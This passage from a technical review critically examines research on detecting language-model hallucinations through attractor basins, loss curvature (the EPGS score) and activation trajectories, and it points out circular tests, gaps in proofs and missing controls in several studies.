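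The margin did poorly on questions with a conflicting code in the prompt, with an AUROC below 0.75. These are the only questions in which the model knew the entity and could still answer wrongly. In 96% of these cases the nearest reference point belonged to the right entity, but that didn't show which code the model would write. Liang and colleagues say their theory predicts this, because the learned code and the one in the prompt compete as the model writes, so a measurement before the first digit comes too early. In one example from a model trained on a single wording, the prompt gave 98255 and the model wrote 98259.

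A basin also has to withstand disturbances, so a small margin doesn't establish one either. Liang and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the network's input token vectors. The model still recalled every code when the noise was 0.5% of a vector's typical length, but it failed about 6% of the time at 1% and almost always at 2%. They ran this test only on known entities. A separate measure of how well the digits agreed averaged 0.97 for known entities and 0.62 for unknown ones. This suggests that hallucinated codes are less stable, but it doesn't show whether later layers pull their activations back.

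The model can also recall facts without this geometry. After Liang and colleagues trained it on one wording instead of 53, it still recalled all 1,600 codes when asked in that wording, but the margin's AUROC fell to 0.434 with the facts in the feed-forward blocks. For the other placements of the same size, the AUROC ranged from 0.536 to 0.649. With only 50 facts in the feed-forward blocks, it was 0.988. The AUROC also depends on the layer. In a variant of the main experiment, the margin separated known from unknown entities perfectly at layers 29 and 30, but its AUROC was only 0.725 at the final layer.

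### Confidence without a basin

If a hallucination has no basin, it may seem odd that the model can be so sure of it. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the output layer, which applies the same matrix to every activation, familiar or not. As models grow, the gap between their two highest scores tends to widen, even on questions they get wrong. In the models they tested, entropy drops below 0.1 once this gap exceeds about 5. If the gaps on wrong answers follow an exponential distribution with mean $\bar\Delta$, the share of wrong answers given with such confidence is

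$$C=e^{-5/\bar\Delta}.$$

On TriviaQA, the mean gap was 1.59 for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and 3.01 for one with 14 billion. The formula gives 4% and 19%, and the measured shares were 5.5% and 21.2%. The larger model made fewer errors but was confident in a larger share of them.

The formula explains how confident errors could arise without a basin, though they could also arise with one. Liang and colleagues didn't measure the margin on these questions, but they trained linear probes on activations from less confident answers and tested them on the confident ones. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.75, while entropy was close to chance at 0.54. The activations therefore contain some information about confident errors that entropy doesn't capture, but that information may not be distance from a basin.

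### A perfect score on real facts

To test facts learned in original training, Liang and colleagues asked the unmodified Qwen model 196 questions: 120 about national capitals, 40 about official languages and 36 about continents. It got 149 right. The margin separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.622 for entropy and 0.809 for a linear probe.

This score is due in large part to how the reference points were chosen. Each of the 149 facts that the model got right had one, made by averaging the model's activations over three wordings, and the other 47 facts had none. So all the questions with right answers, and only those, had a reference point built from the same fact.

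A small example shows how much this helps. Four questions lie on a line at 0, 10, 20 and 30, and each has three wordings, located at its position and 1 to either side. We pick two questions at random and label them "correct" without looking at any answers. If we pick the ones at 0 and 20, the reference points are also at 0 and 20. Every wording of these two questions is within 1 of a reference point, and every wording of the other two is at least 9 away, so the AUROC is 1.000. The other five possible pairs also give 1.000, so a random labeling separates the questions as perfectly as the true one.

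The appendix doesn't state whether the test prompts were among the wordings averaged. If they were, the right answers would look even closer, but only by a limited amount. When wordings scatter independently around a fact at a typical distance $s$, each lies about $0.82s$ from an average of three that includes it and $1.15s$ from an average of three others. Testing on a new wording would therefore not solve the problem. In the example, a wording that lies 2 to the right of its question would be 2 from its own reference point, and the same wording of the other questions would be at least 8 from any reference point.

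A fair test would leave out the reference point for the fact in question. In the example, the "correct" question at 0 would then be 20 from the nearest remaining point and the "wrong" one at 10 would be 10 away, so the advantage would disappear. Shuffling the labels and repeating the original test would also show how much of the 1.000 comes from how the test is constructed.

The method currently works like a lookup in a list of checked facts. Someone has to know the right answers to make the list, so those questions don't need a detector. The method would be useful if the list also helped with questions that aren't on it.

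### Questions outside the list

Liang and colleagues tested this by keeping only the reference points for capitals. They also trained a small network on the capital questions to predict the margin from an activation without reference points. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Questions | Distance to capital points | Trained predictor | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capitals | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.844 |
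| Languages | 0.171 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Continents | 0.528 | 0.620 | 0.512 |
| Languages and continents together | 0.849 | 0.887 | 0.670 |

For languages, right answers usually lay farther from the capitals than wrong ones did, so the distance ranked most pairs in the wrong order. For continents, it was little better than guessing. The combined score of 0.849 is misleading because it averages over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer, including pairs with one question from each subject. These mixed pairs must have scored above 0.849, since each subject alone scored below it, so the distance mostly separated language questions from continent questions.

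The predictor's 0.887 is better evidence, because it did reasonably well within each subject. Liang and colleagues take it as a sign that being in a basin looks similar whatever the fact. However, entropy was also perfect on languages, and the predictor beat it by only 0.108 on continents. The predictor had indirect access to the correct labels too, because it learned from margins that already reflected which capitals the model knew. A network trained directly on those labels reached 0.827 on the two new subjects. The result suggests that some information about correctness carries over between similar kinds of fact, but this could happen without basins.

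The method did not transfer to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The reference points for capitals gave an AUROC of 0.476, no better than chance. New reference points made from the 59 TruthfulQA questions that the model got right raised it to 0.858, but this construction is also circular. Liang and colleagues accept that a model can produce a misconception from a "well-formed (but misleading) basin". Their account of hallucination as a missing basin therefore covers gaps in a model's knowledge but not entrenched errors.

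### A basin around the default state

Cherukuri and Varshney define the default state $\mu^{(\ell)}$ as the average activation at layer $\ell$ over about 1,000 prompts with little content, such as "The" or "Hello". They call a ball of radius $r$ around this state a hallucination basin if any activation that enters it stays inside through the following layers and all activations inside it lead to the same output probabilities, whatever the prompt was.

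An activation stays inside if the layers pull it toward the center. They call a layer $f_\ell$ radially contractive if, for some $\alpha<1$,

$$\lVert f_\ell(h)-\mu^{(\ell+1)}\rVert\le\alpha\,\lVert h-\mu^{(\ell)}\rVert .$$

The trapping theorem states that after $k$ such layers, an activation that entered the ball is at most $\alpha^k r$ from the center. With $\alpha=0.9$, 20 layers would reduce the distance to at most about 12% of $r$. The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the layers contract and only multiplies their contraction factors together.

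In another theorem, Cherukuri and Varshney try to derive the contraction from attention that spreads almost evenly over the prompt, as if the model had found nothing relevant in it. Their proof gives the factor $\alpha=L_N(1+L_A+L_F)$, where $L_N$, $L_A$ and $L_F$ limit how much the normalization step, the attention block and the feed-forward block can stretch a difference between two activations. The proof assumes that $L_N$ is below 1, but this doesn't guarantee that $\alpha$ is. If $L_N$ is 0.8 and the other two are 0.25 each, $\alpha$ is 1.2 and the bound allows the distance to grow. Cherukuri and Varshney state that a suitable radius and a high enough spread of attention bring $\alpha$ below 1, but they don't prove it. They also place the normalization after each layer's sum, whereas the Llama and Qwen models in their experiments normalize the input to each block.

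Their account also predicts that the geometry depends on how many valid answers a task has. If there is only one, hallucinations should collapse toward a point while factual activations stay spread out. If there are many, as in summarization, both should be spread out. In their measurements, the variance of factual activations was 1.82 to 10.00 times that of hallucinated ones on factual questions, 1.01 to 1.45 times on summaries and 1.16 to 1.39 times on TruthfulQA, which fits this prediction.

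It doesn't fit the theorem that they offer for it:

$$\frac{\text{variance of factual activations}}{\text{variance of hallucinated activations}}\;\ge\; C\log_2(|\mathcal A|+1),$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of valid answers. The logarithm is 1 for a single answer and about 10 for 1,000, so for a given $C$ the minimum is highest for summaries, where the measured ratios were among the lowest. This isn't a strict contradiction, because $C$ is unknown and could differ between tasks. But then the theorem doesn't explain the pattern.

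For questions with several popular misconceptions, another theorem divides the hallucinated activations into $K$ basins by assigning each activation to the nearest of $K$ centers. This procedure can divide any set of points, so the division isn't evidence that $K$ basins exist.

In their experiments, Cherukuri and Varshney averaged the activations for factual and hallucinated examples separately over 70% of each dataset, then scored the remaining examples by which average was closer, without using the default state. Scoring held-out examples avoids the circularity of the 196-fact test. The table gives the AUROC at the best layer. MuSiQue has questions that require combining several passages, HaluEval has question-answering and summarization parts, and FEVER consists of claims to verify.

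| Model | MuSiQue | HaluEval questions | FEVER | TruthfulQA | HaluEval summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.912 | 0.727 | 0.515 | 0.607 | 0.508 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.681 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.702 | 0.771 | 0.669 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.728 | 0.738 | 0.663 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.571 | – | 0.944 | – |
| Mistral-7B | – | 0.704 | – | 0.939 | – |

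In the four small models, separation is better on HaluEval's questions than on TruthfulQA. Cherukuri and Varshney attribute this to confident false memories, which they say look the same as true ones. In the two larger models, separation is better on TruthfulQA, with a score of about 0.94. Their explanation doesn't account for this reversal, though the larger models' results come from only 1,000 examples per dataset.

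The perfect scores on MuSiQue are also suspicious because Llama-3.2-1B reached 1.000 at its first layer, where it can hardly have combined several passages to work out an answer. The prompt templates for MuSiQue and HaluEval's questions already contain an answer, so the scores may come from superficial differences between the right and wrong answers, such as their length or last word.

In a final experiment, Cherukuri and Varshney pushed activations toward the hallucination average while the model was writing. This raised the estimated probability of hallucination more than pushing in a random or perpendicular direction did. But the estimate came from a classifier trained to tell factual activations from hallucinated ones, so moving an activation toward the hallucinated group should raise its score even if the text is no less accurate. The experiment also used only five prompts. None of these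 tests measures whether hallucinations lie near the default state, so the account's central claim remains untested.

### Swapping activations between right and wrong answers

Akarlar looked for prompts that a model sometimes completes correctly and sometimes doesn't, so that the prompt can't explain the difference. The 28-layer model Qwen2.5-1.5B completed each of 61 prompts 20 times. On 27 of them it gave at least two right and two wrong answers. For example, it completed "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" correctly with Naypyidaw 3 times and with Yangon, the former capital, 17 times. Twelve of the 27 prompts contained a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," and eight were about something fictitious.

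Akarlar then swapped activations between runs of the same prompt. Just after the first generated token, Akarlar replaced the activation at one layer of a correct run with the one from a wrong run, let the model continue, and checked whether the answer became wrong. Akarlar also did the reverse, to test whether an activation from a correct run could correct a wrong run. Each layer had 24 trials in each direction, three for each of eight prompts.

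Activations from wrong runs corrupted correct runs in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer and 68.5% on average across layers. Activations from correct runs fixed wrong runs in 33.3% of trials at the most effective layer and 16.0% on average. Akarlar concludes that hallucinations are easy to trigger and hard to reverse.

The best-layer figures are unreliable because picking the best of 28 layers favors lucky results. Akarlar ran the same swap, at layer 20 after the first token, in three parts of the study. The correction rate was 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5%, while the corruption rate was 87.5% the first time and between 58% and 67% the other two times. The asymmetry is more robust, because corruption at its least effective layer (54.2%) was still more common than correction at its most effective layer.

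Three controls tested whether the corrections were genuine. Swapping in an activation from a right answer to a different prompt corrected 12.5% of wrong runs, as did swapping in one from another wrong run. With no swap, the model answered correctly 10.4% of the time. The 33.3% correction rate is significantly higher than the no-swap rate ($p=0.025$), but the comparison with a different prompt is borderline ($p=0.056$), and neither test corrects for choosing among 28 layers.

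None of the controls tested corruption, which is a serious gap because wrong answers were more common to begin with. If a swap simply disrupted the run and the model then chose again at its usual odds, about 10% of wrong runs would become right. About 77% of right runs would become wrong, assuming that the share of outputs that were neither right nor wrong was the same for the eight prompts in the experiment as for the 27 prompts overall, about 13%. Akarlar's averages of 16.0% and 68.5% aren't far from these figures, so much of the asymmetry could arise without any attractors.

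Wrong continuations are also easier to produce by accident than right ones. A right answer to the prompt about the Amazon has to reject the premise, and many fluent continuations accept it. A disturbance that disrupts the model's computation would therefore usually turn a right answer into a wrong one. One could test whether this explains the result by putting an activation from another right run, or from an unrelated prompt, into a right run. If the answer became wrong about as often as in the original experiment, the hallucinated activation would have had no special effect.

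Another of Akarlar's observations looks more like evidence of a basin. When a direction associated with hallucination was removed from the activations, the model still hallucinated, and the signal reappeared within two or three steps. The later layers could have pulled the activations back. But the model also takes its earlier output as input at every step, so once it has written "Yangon", the text alone could bring the signal back. Akarlar describes this work as preliminary and doesn't report the same test on correct answers.

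Akarlar also found that the activation at the end of a prompt, before the model writes anything, predicts how often the model will hallucinate, with a correlation of 0.776. Most of that correlation comes from differences between types of prompt. Within each type, the correlation was −0.05 for prompts about fictitious things, −0.20 for prompts with a false premise, and 0.45 for factual questions, of which there were only 14.

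Results from one small model may not apply to others. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) tracked the activations for right and wrong one-word answers through the layers of four models. The two sets of activations rotated away from each other in LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and StableLM-2 1.6B, but not in Qwen2 1.5B, a close relative of the model that Akarlar used. Theorists also disagree about which basins should be wide. In *Reasoning as Attractor Dynamics*, Awadhiya proposes that correct mathematical reasoning has deep, wide basins and that hallucinations are sharp, unstable minima, which is nearly the opposite of Akarlar's view.

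### Predictions that would separate the accounts

The accounts conflict most directly over invented subjects. In Akarlar's experiment, the model made up details about the fictitious Darvesian Mountains in all 20 runs, and Akarlar takes such results as a sign that the hallucination basin dominates. Liang and colleagues would mostly expect no basin there. The count doesn't show which account is right, because it treats every made-up detail as the same outcome. If the model put the mountains in 20 different countries, the runs would all get the same label without reaching a common end state. If it kept naming the same country, even after a nudge to its activations, that would be evidence for a basin.

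A more general test would nudge activations partway through the network and measure whether later layers shrink the displacement relative to the activation's length. It should compare right answers with hallucinations of equal confidence. If hallucinations have no basin, displacements should shrink for right answers but persist or grow for hallucinations. If hallucinations have a basin of either kind, displacements should shrink for both.

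Comparing hallucinations about unrelated questions could distinguish a default state from separate basins. Cherukuri and Varshney's account implies that the activations for these hallucinations move toward each other and toward the activation for "Hello", and that the output no longer depends on the question. The answer "Yangon" counts against this as a general explanation, since a model whose output didn't depend on the question would be unlikely to name a city in Myanmar. The account could still hold for vaguer errors, and each of the three accounts may describe a different kind of hallucination.

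Some of Akarlar's prompts could show whether the asymmetry comes from basins or from how common wrong answers are, because the model usually answered them correctly. It gave 15 right answers and 5 wrong ones when the prompt began by calling Tokyo the capital of China, and 13 right and 4 wrong on a prompt about the capital of Kazakhstan. If hallucinations are harder to leave than right answers, corruption should still succeed more often than correction on these prompts. If the asymmetry only reflects how common each kind of answer is, correction should succeed more often.

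## Can loss curvature tell a fact from a confident error?

Flat and sharp minima describe a whole network, but curvature could also be measured for a single answer. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) proposes that a fact lies in a flat region of the loss because the model learned it from many contexts and many weights support it. In this account, an entrenched error, or "stubborn hallucination", lies in a sharp region because the model memorized it from a few noisy examples. The model gives both answers confidently and repeats them when resampled, so entropy can't tell them apart, but curvature might.

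Confident errors are common enough to matter. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three open models on finance questions. Wrong answers that stayed the same in all eight resamples made up 5% of all answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 14% from Gemma-2-9B and 19% from Qwen3-8B. Newer models make these errors too. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models judged whether texts contained hallucinations, and their mistakes were most frequent in the highest confidence range.

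### How the score works

Computing the Hessian for every answer would be too slow, so Liew and colleagues use gradients instead. Their method is called embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity, or EPGS. The model first answers the question, and its own answer then serves as the label, so nobody has to know the correct one. A separate program finds the named entity in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan" in a sentence about who directed *Inception*, and the loss counts only the tokens of that name. The method computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights of the last transformer block. It then adds Gaussian noise to the input embeddings (the question's token vectors) and computes the gradient again. The score is

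$$S=\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert\,\bigl(1-\cos(g_{\text{clean}},g_{\text{noisy}})\bigr),$$

and a high score marks a likely error.

Suppose the block had only two weights. If noise turns the gradient from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.3), the clean norm is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.96, so the score is 0.02. If noise turns the gradient by a right angle, from (3, 4) to (4, −3), the clean norm is 5 and the cosine is 0, so the score is 5. The same turn applied to a gradient of (0.03, 0.04) gives a score of only 0.05. An answer with a very small clean gradient therefore gets a low score however far the noise turns that gradient.

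In the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B correctly named the troposphere as the lowest level of the atmosphere, with a score of 19.5. It named Oracle instead of Ceefax as the world's first teletext service, with a score of 87.3.

### What the tests found

The main tests used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on four datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions (real Google searches) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). To isolate entrenched errors in two of the models and three of the datasets, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers per question at temperature 1.0 and kept the questions whose answers largely agreed in meaning. The table gives the AUROCs on these questions. Length-normalized entropy averages uncertainty over the answer's tokens, P(False) comes from asking the model whether its answer is false, and discrete semantic entropy counts sampled answers without using their probabilities.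 Effective rank and EigenScore measure how varied the hidden states are.

| Method | Llama-2: TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions | Llama-3: TriviaQA | SQuAD | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.610 | 0.582 | 0.664 | 0.536 |
| P(False) | 0.537 | 0.580 | 0.675 | 0.626 | 0.498 | 0.655 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.687 | 0.584 | 0.612 | 0.663 | 0.592 | 0.715 |
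| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.653 | 0.581 | 0.602 | 0.695 | 0.580 | 0.761 |
| Effective rank | 0.680 | 0.593 | 0.582 | 0.687 | 0.609 | 0.757 |
| EigenScore | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.578 | 0.669 | 0.586 | 0.757 |
| EPGS | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.702 | 0.719 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

EPGS came first every time. Its lead over the next best method was about 0.12 on SQuAD for both models, but at most 0.03 on the other two datasets. On the full datasets, which include answers the model was unsure of, it also came first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with AUROCs from 0.692 to 0.973, the highest of them on SVAMP.

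These results depend on how wrong answers are identified. The labels came from BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. When Liew and colleagues repeated the test on the full datasets with labels based on shared words, EPGS came first in only 6 of the 12 combinations, and in none of the three on SQuAD. They attribute this to the stricter labels, which they say reject valid paraphrases. They may be right, but BERTScore can also accept a wrong answer that resembles the right one, and they didn't repeat the test on entrenched errors with the word-based labels. Some of the reference answers are also poor. For example, the paper lists "GED" as an entrenched error on a question about which certificate people often earn after graduating from high school, where the reference answer is "elementary school education certificate".

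Gradients from the last block worked best in 10 of 12 cases, and those from a middle block were slightly better in the other two. Counting every token instead of only the named entity lowered the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.613 for Llama-2 on Natural Questions, but by less than 0.01 for either model on TriviaQA, where answers are short. Changing the temperature used to generate the answer made little difference.

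### What the theorem covers

Liew and colleagues justify the score with a bound on the gradient after the noise:

$$\lVert g_{\text{noisy}}\rVert\;\lesssim\;\lambda_{\max}(H)\,\lVert\nu\rVert .$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and $\nu$ is a change to the weights that would have the same effect as the noise. For a layer that computes $Wh$, such a change always exists. If noise shifts the layer's input by $\Delta h$, adding $W\Delta h\,h^\top/\lVert h\rVert^2$ to $W$ makes the original input produce the same output as the noisy one. After a small change $\nu$, the gradient is roughly the old gradient plus $H\nu$. The bound follows if the old gradient is zero.

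That assumption is false. Training minimizes the average loss over a huge body of text, which doesn't make the gradient zero for each individual answer. If it did, $\lVert g_{\text{clean}}\rVert$ would also be zero and every answer would score 0, so the method couldn't tell answers apart.

The bound is also one-sided. For a given size of $\nu$, a large gradient implies high curvature, but a small gradient doesn't rule it out. If the Hessian has eigenvalues of 100 and 0, a step of 0.1 in the high-curvature direction produces a gradient of 10, while the same step in the flat direction produces none. An error with high curvature could therefore have a small gradient and appear flat.

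The derivation has another gap. For one token, the gradient of a weight matrix is $a h^\top$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $a$ is the gradient at its output. Noise changes $h$ but the matching change to the weights does not, so the two gradients differ even when the outputs agree. The cosine between the clean and noisy gradients is $\cos(a,a')\cos(h,h')$. If noise rotates $h$ by 60°, the factor $1-\cos$ in the score is at least 0.5 even if the loss has no curvature, so that factor partly measures how far the noise rotates the activations.

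### Were the errors as confident as the facts?

Liew and colleagues also measured the curvature directly. They took 50 facts and 50 entrenched errors from TriviaQA, all with a probability above 80%, and computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue for each answer in Llama-3-8B. This eigenvalue correlated with the EPGS score at 0.855 and was on average 2.5 times larger for the errors.

This is the most direct evidence for the hypothesis, but a cutoff of 80% leaves room for large differences in confidence. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, and let $z$ be the lead of its preferred answer's score over the other's. The loss is $-\log p$ with $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and its derivatives with respect to the weights are

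$$g=-(1-p)\nabla z,\qquad H=p(1-p)\,\nabla z\,\nabla z^\top-(1-p)\nabla^2z .$$

The gradient and the curvature both contain the factor $1-p$, so they shrink as confidence rises, as the output-layer Jacobian norm does. If $\nabla z$ stays the same and the last term is negligible, raising $p$ from 80% to 99% makes the gradient 20 times smaller and the curvature 16 times smaller. If every fact had a probability of 98% and every error 95%, the errors would be 2.4 times sharper, which is almost the whole reported difference. The score and the curvature would also be correlated across answers simply because both depend on $p$.

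The paper doesn't report matching facts and errors by confidence within the range above 80%, and their confidence probably differed. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that the stated confidence of recent models from several families was usually lower for hallucinated answers than for correct ones, though often high for both. Right and wrong answers weren't matched on the questions that Liew and colleagues selected for agreement, either. If semantic entropy were equally low for both, its AUROC on those questions would be about 0.5, but it was 0.715, and 0.761 for the discrete version.

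Confidence probably isn't the whole explanation, though. The gradient at the output matrix depends directly on the output probabilities, so it should work well if EPGS only measures confidence, but its AUROC on SQuAD was between 0.46 and 0.55. The last block may therefore contribute something through $\nabla z$, which describes how strongly its weights affect the choice between answers. One could test this by pairing each error with a fact whose named entity has the same probability, then comparing their curvature.

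### Noise larger than the signal

A test of local curvature should use small disturbances, but the default noise is 8 times as long as the original embeddings in Llama-2, 14 times in Llama-3 and 47 times in Mistral. When random noise is 14 times as long as a vector, the cosine similarity between the original and noisy versions is only about 0.07, so little of the question remains. The theorem relies on small steps and doesn't apply at this scale.

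Increasing the noise another tenfold didn't hurt detection. Liew and colleagues report that performance varies by less than 2% across noise levels and conclude that sharpness is a large-scale feature of the loss surface. Their figures for Llama-2 on SQuAD vary more, with an AUROC of 0.785 at the lowest noise level, 0.692 at the default and 0.798 at the highest.

The score has a simpler explanation. If noise wipes out the question, the noisy gradient may be nearly perpendicular to the clean one for almost every answer. The factor $1-\cos$ is then close to 1, so the score is close to the clean gradient norm, which largely measures confidence. Liew and colleagues don't report how well that norm works alone.

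They also tried replacing the noise with changes to the prompt. For Llama-2 on TriviaQA, adding "I just drank a coffee" gave an AUROC of 0.760, compared with 0.763 for noise and 0.761 for dropout. They see the match between noise and dropout as confirmation that noise in the input acts like a change in the weights. But the noise makes the question unreadable, while the remark about coffee doesn't. Since such different disturbances give nearly the same result, the clean gradient norm, which is common to all the scores, probably accounts for most of it. The comparison needs repeating in any case, because the values for another prompt change, "Please answer this:", are identical to those for noise to four decimal places in all six cases.

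A gradient's direction, as well as its size, can help predict whether a model's answer is correct. *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) computed gradients for a fixed reply, such as "Sure", instead of the model's own answer. It compared each gradient's direction with average directions from labeled examples and trained a small classifier on the similarities. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.86 for eleven models on four datasets. This weakens the case that gradient methods only measure confidence, but it doesn't support the curvature hypothesis, because a gradient's direction doesn't measure how sharply the loss curves. The test also didn't examine confident errors separately.

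### Memorized errors that break a pattern

Research on image classifiers offers better evidence that the loss curves sharply around some memorized errors. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) gave random wrong labels to a small share of training images and trained networks on them. They then measured how sharply the loss curved around each image as its pixels changed. With 1% of the labels wrong, curvature identified the mislabeled images in CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.842 for low confidence. On CIFAR-100, the values were 0.909 and 0.850. With 10% wrong, the AUROC for curvature was still clearly higher on CIFAR-10, but only 0.009 higher on CIFAR-100.

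They averaged the curvature over all of training because a single measurement at the end was less informative. Once the network had fit its training images, it grew more confident in their labels, and the softmax flattened the loss around them. This matters for EPGS, which measures only the finished model.

In one CIFAR-100 network, 36 of the 60 images with the highest loss curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with different labels. Duplicates with the same label didn't have unusually high curvature. An error that conflicts with the rest of the data can thus have high curvature, while one that is repeated consistently in the data may not.

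Curvature also isn't a direct measure of memorization, let alone of error. A theorem in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) uses input curvature to set an upper limit on memorization, so an example with high curvature may or may not be memorized. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that the average curvature over the training images rose as an image-generating model began to copy them, but the curvature of an individual image didn't predict how often the model copied it.

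### Sharp one at a time, flat on average

In language models, the relationship between curvature and memorization reverses when we average curvature over many texts. Suppose each of 100 memorized passages has a curvature of 100 along its own direction in weight space and none along the others. Averaged over all the passages, the curvature along each of these directions is 1. If every passage also has a curvature of 10 along one shared direction, the average there is 10. The shared direction therefore looks sharper in the average, although for any single passage the passage's own direction is sharper.

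Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used this reversal to remove memorized text. They estimated the average curvature of the feed-forward weights in three late layers of OLMo-2-7B, then removed the flattest directions. The edited model retained these shares of its original performance:

| Ability | Share retained |
| --- | --- |
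| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without one | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

On one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220.

This supports part of the hypothesis, since verbatim memories depended on narrowly used directions and general skills didn't. But recalling true facts also depended on these directions, and rarer facts seemed to depend on them more. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few percentage points at most, while accuracy on rare ones, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% of its original value. Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations only roughly by frequency, and they didn't compare true beliefs with false ones.

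They came closer to that comparison with an image classifier they had trained with random wrong labels on 10% of its images. Before the edit, the classifier gave the memorized wrong label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit removed narrowly used directions, it gave the wrong label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. The edit corrected most of the errors because the network had learned from other images what a dog looks like, and it could still apply that general rule. A language model has no comparable rule for working out that Austin is the capital of Texas, so it has to memorize that answer just as it would have to memorize *Houston*.

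### A misconception that everyone repeats

According to the hypothesis, the loss is flat around a claim when many contexts support it, and a falsehood can have that support too. If thousands of texts repeat a misconception in different words, the model should learn it as robustly as a fact, and the loss around it should be flat. The loss around a fact that appears only once or twice should be sharp. Liew and colleagues accept the second consequence and warn that EPGS may flag rare facts as hallucinations. They regard this as desirable caution in high-stakes uses, but it might also lead a doctor to doubt a correct answer about a rare disease.

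Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) didn't measure curvature, but *When the Wrong Key Wins* shows that exposure can strengthen an answer whether or not it is right. They trained three models further on facts about invented people and varied how often one fact appeared relative to another. The more often an association appeared, the more the models favored the matching person when later asked to choose. The effect grew from 0.013 to 0.564 on their preference scale in the most responsive model, and from 0.002 to 0.064 in the least responsive.

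Tong and colleagues also replaced the embedding of an important keyword in the input with an average one. If errors were more brittle than facts, this should have affected them more. The preference between the two candidate answers shifted by an average of 0.453 for 454 wrong answers and 0.500 for 612 right ones. The errors were therefore no more sensitive, at least on these questions, where a strong but misleading association often competed with the right answer. This counts against the idea that disturbing the input exposes errors, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis about curvature in weight space.

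TruthfulQA is the closest available test of widely repeated errors. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) put its questions to models in several prompt formats. The chat version of Llama-2-13B answered 33% correctly and changed its choice between formats on 22%. So it must have given the same wrong answer in every format on at least 45% of the questions, which is about two thirds of its errors. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detection methods mostly detect consistency rather than correctness.

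EPGS did better on TruthfulQA than the hypothesis suggests. Its AUROC was 0.670 for Llama-2, 0.699 for Llama-3 and 0.658 for Mistral, while semantic entropy scored 0.416, 0.549 and 0.419. Its scores must therefore reflect something other than agreement between samples. That may not be curvature, because asking Llama-3 and Mistral whether their answers were false worked almost as well, with AUROCs of 0.689 and 0.647.

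## Does the path of activations show whether reasoning is correct?

A probe usually reads one activation, from one layer at one token. Its accuracy depends on the layer, and it may rely on the topic and wording of the text, which the activation also reflects. Some researchers therefore track how activations change, either across layers at one token or across the steps of a written solution. They hope that correct and incorrect reasoning produce different paths, even when those paths pass through similar regions of activation space.

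### Through the layers

Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, distrust single-layer probes because no layer works best for every task and because a probe trained on one task often fails on another. When they trained linear probes on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy ranged from 56% to 69% depending on the layer. They suspect that such probes learn surface patterns, such as the presence of particular words, and that these patterns matter less in what each layer changes:

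$$d_{t,\ell}=h_{t,\ell+1}-h_{t,\ell},$$

where $h_{t,\ell}$ is the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. They compute this difference for every token and layer, so a 50-token text in a 32-layer model gives 1,600 vectors. An LSTM, a small network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory, takes in these vectors and outputs the probability that the answer is correct.

They first tried simpler measures, such as the length of each change (velocity) and how sharply the path turns (curvature). Velocity did best, but even when they used the correct answers to search for a rule, they found no measure that worked consistently across datasets.

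The LSTM was more accurate than a linear probe. Damirchi and colleagues trained it on one of eight multiple-choice datasets at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over the eight, its accuracy was 83.0% on new questions from the same dataset, compared with 81.0% for the probe. On other datasets, its accuracy was 70.3%, compared with 64.6% for the probe.

Much of this advantage may come from using more of the computation, since the linear probe used only one vector, from the last token at the middle layer. When the LSTM was given the activations themselves instead of the changes, it transferred better after training on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions (83.6% against 79.3%), about equally well after ARC-Easy, and worse after OpenBookQA (69.9% against 76.8%). The changes also contain most of the information in the activations, because they add up to the final activation minus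 the initial one. Order seems to matter, since a network that averaged the changes, ignoring their order, transferred worse in all three cases, at about 73%.

It is hard to explain why the LSTM scored 96.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, after training on ARC-Challenge, but only 85.1% after training on BoolQ itself. Excluding BoolQ from the average reduces the ARC-Challenge-trained LSTM's lead over the linear probe from 8.8 to 4.2 percentage points.

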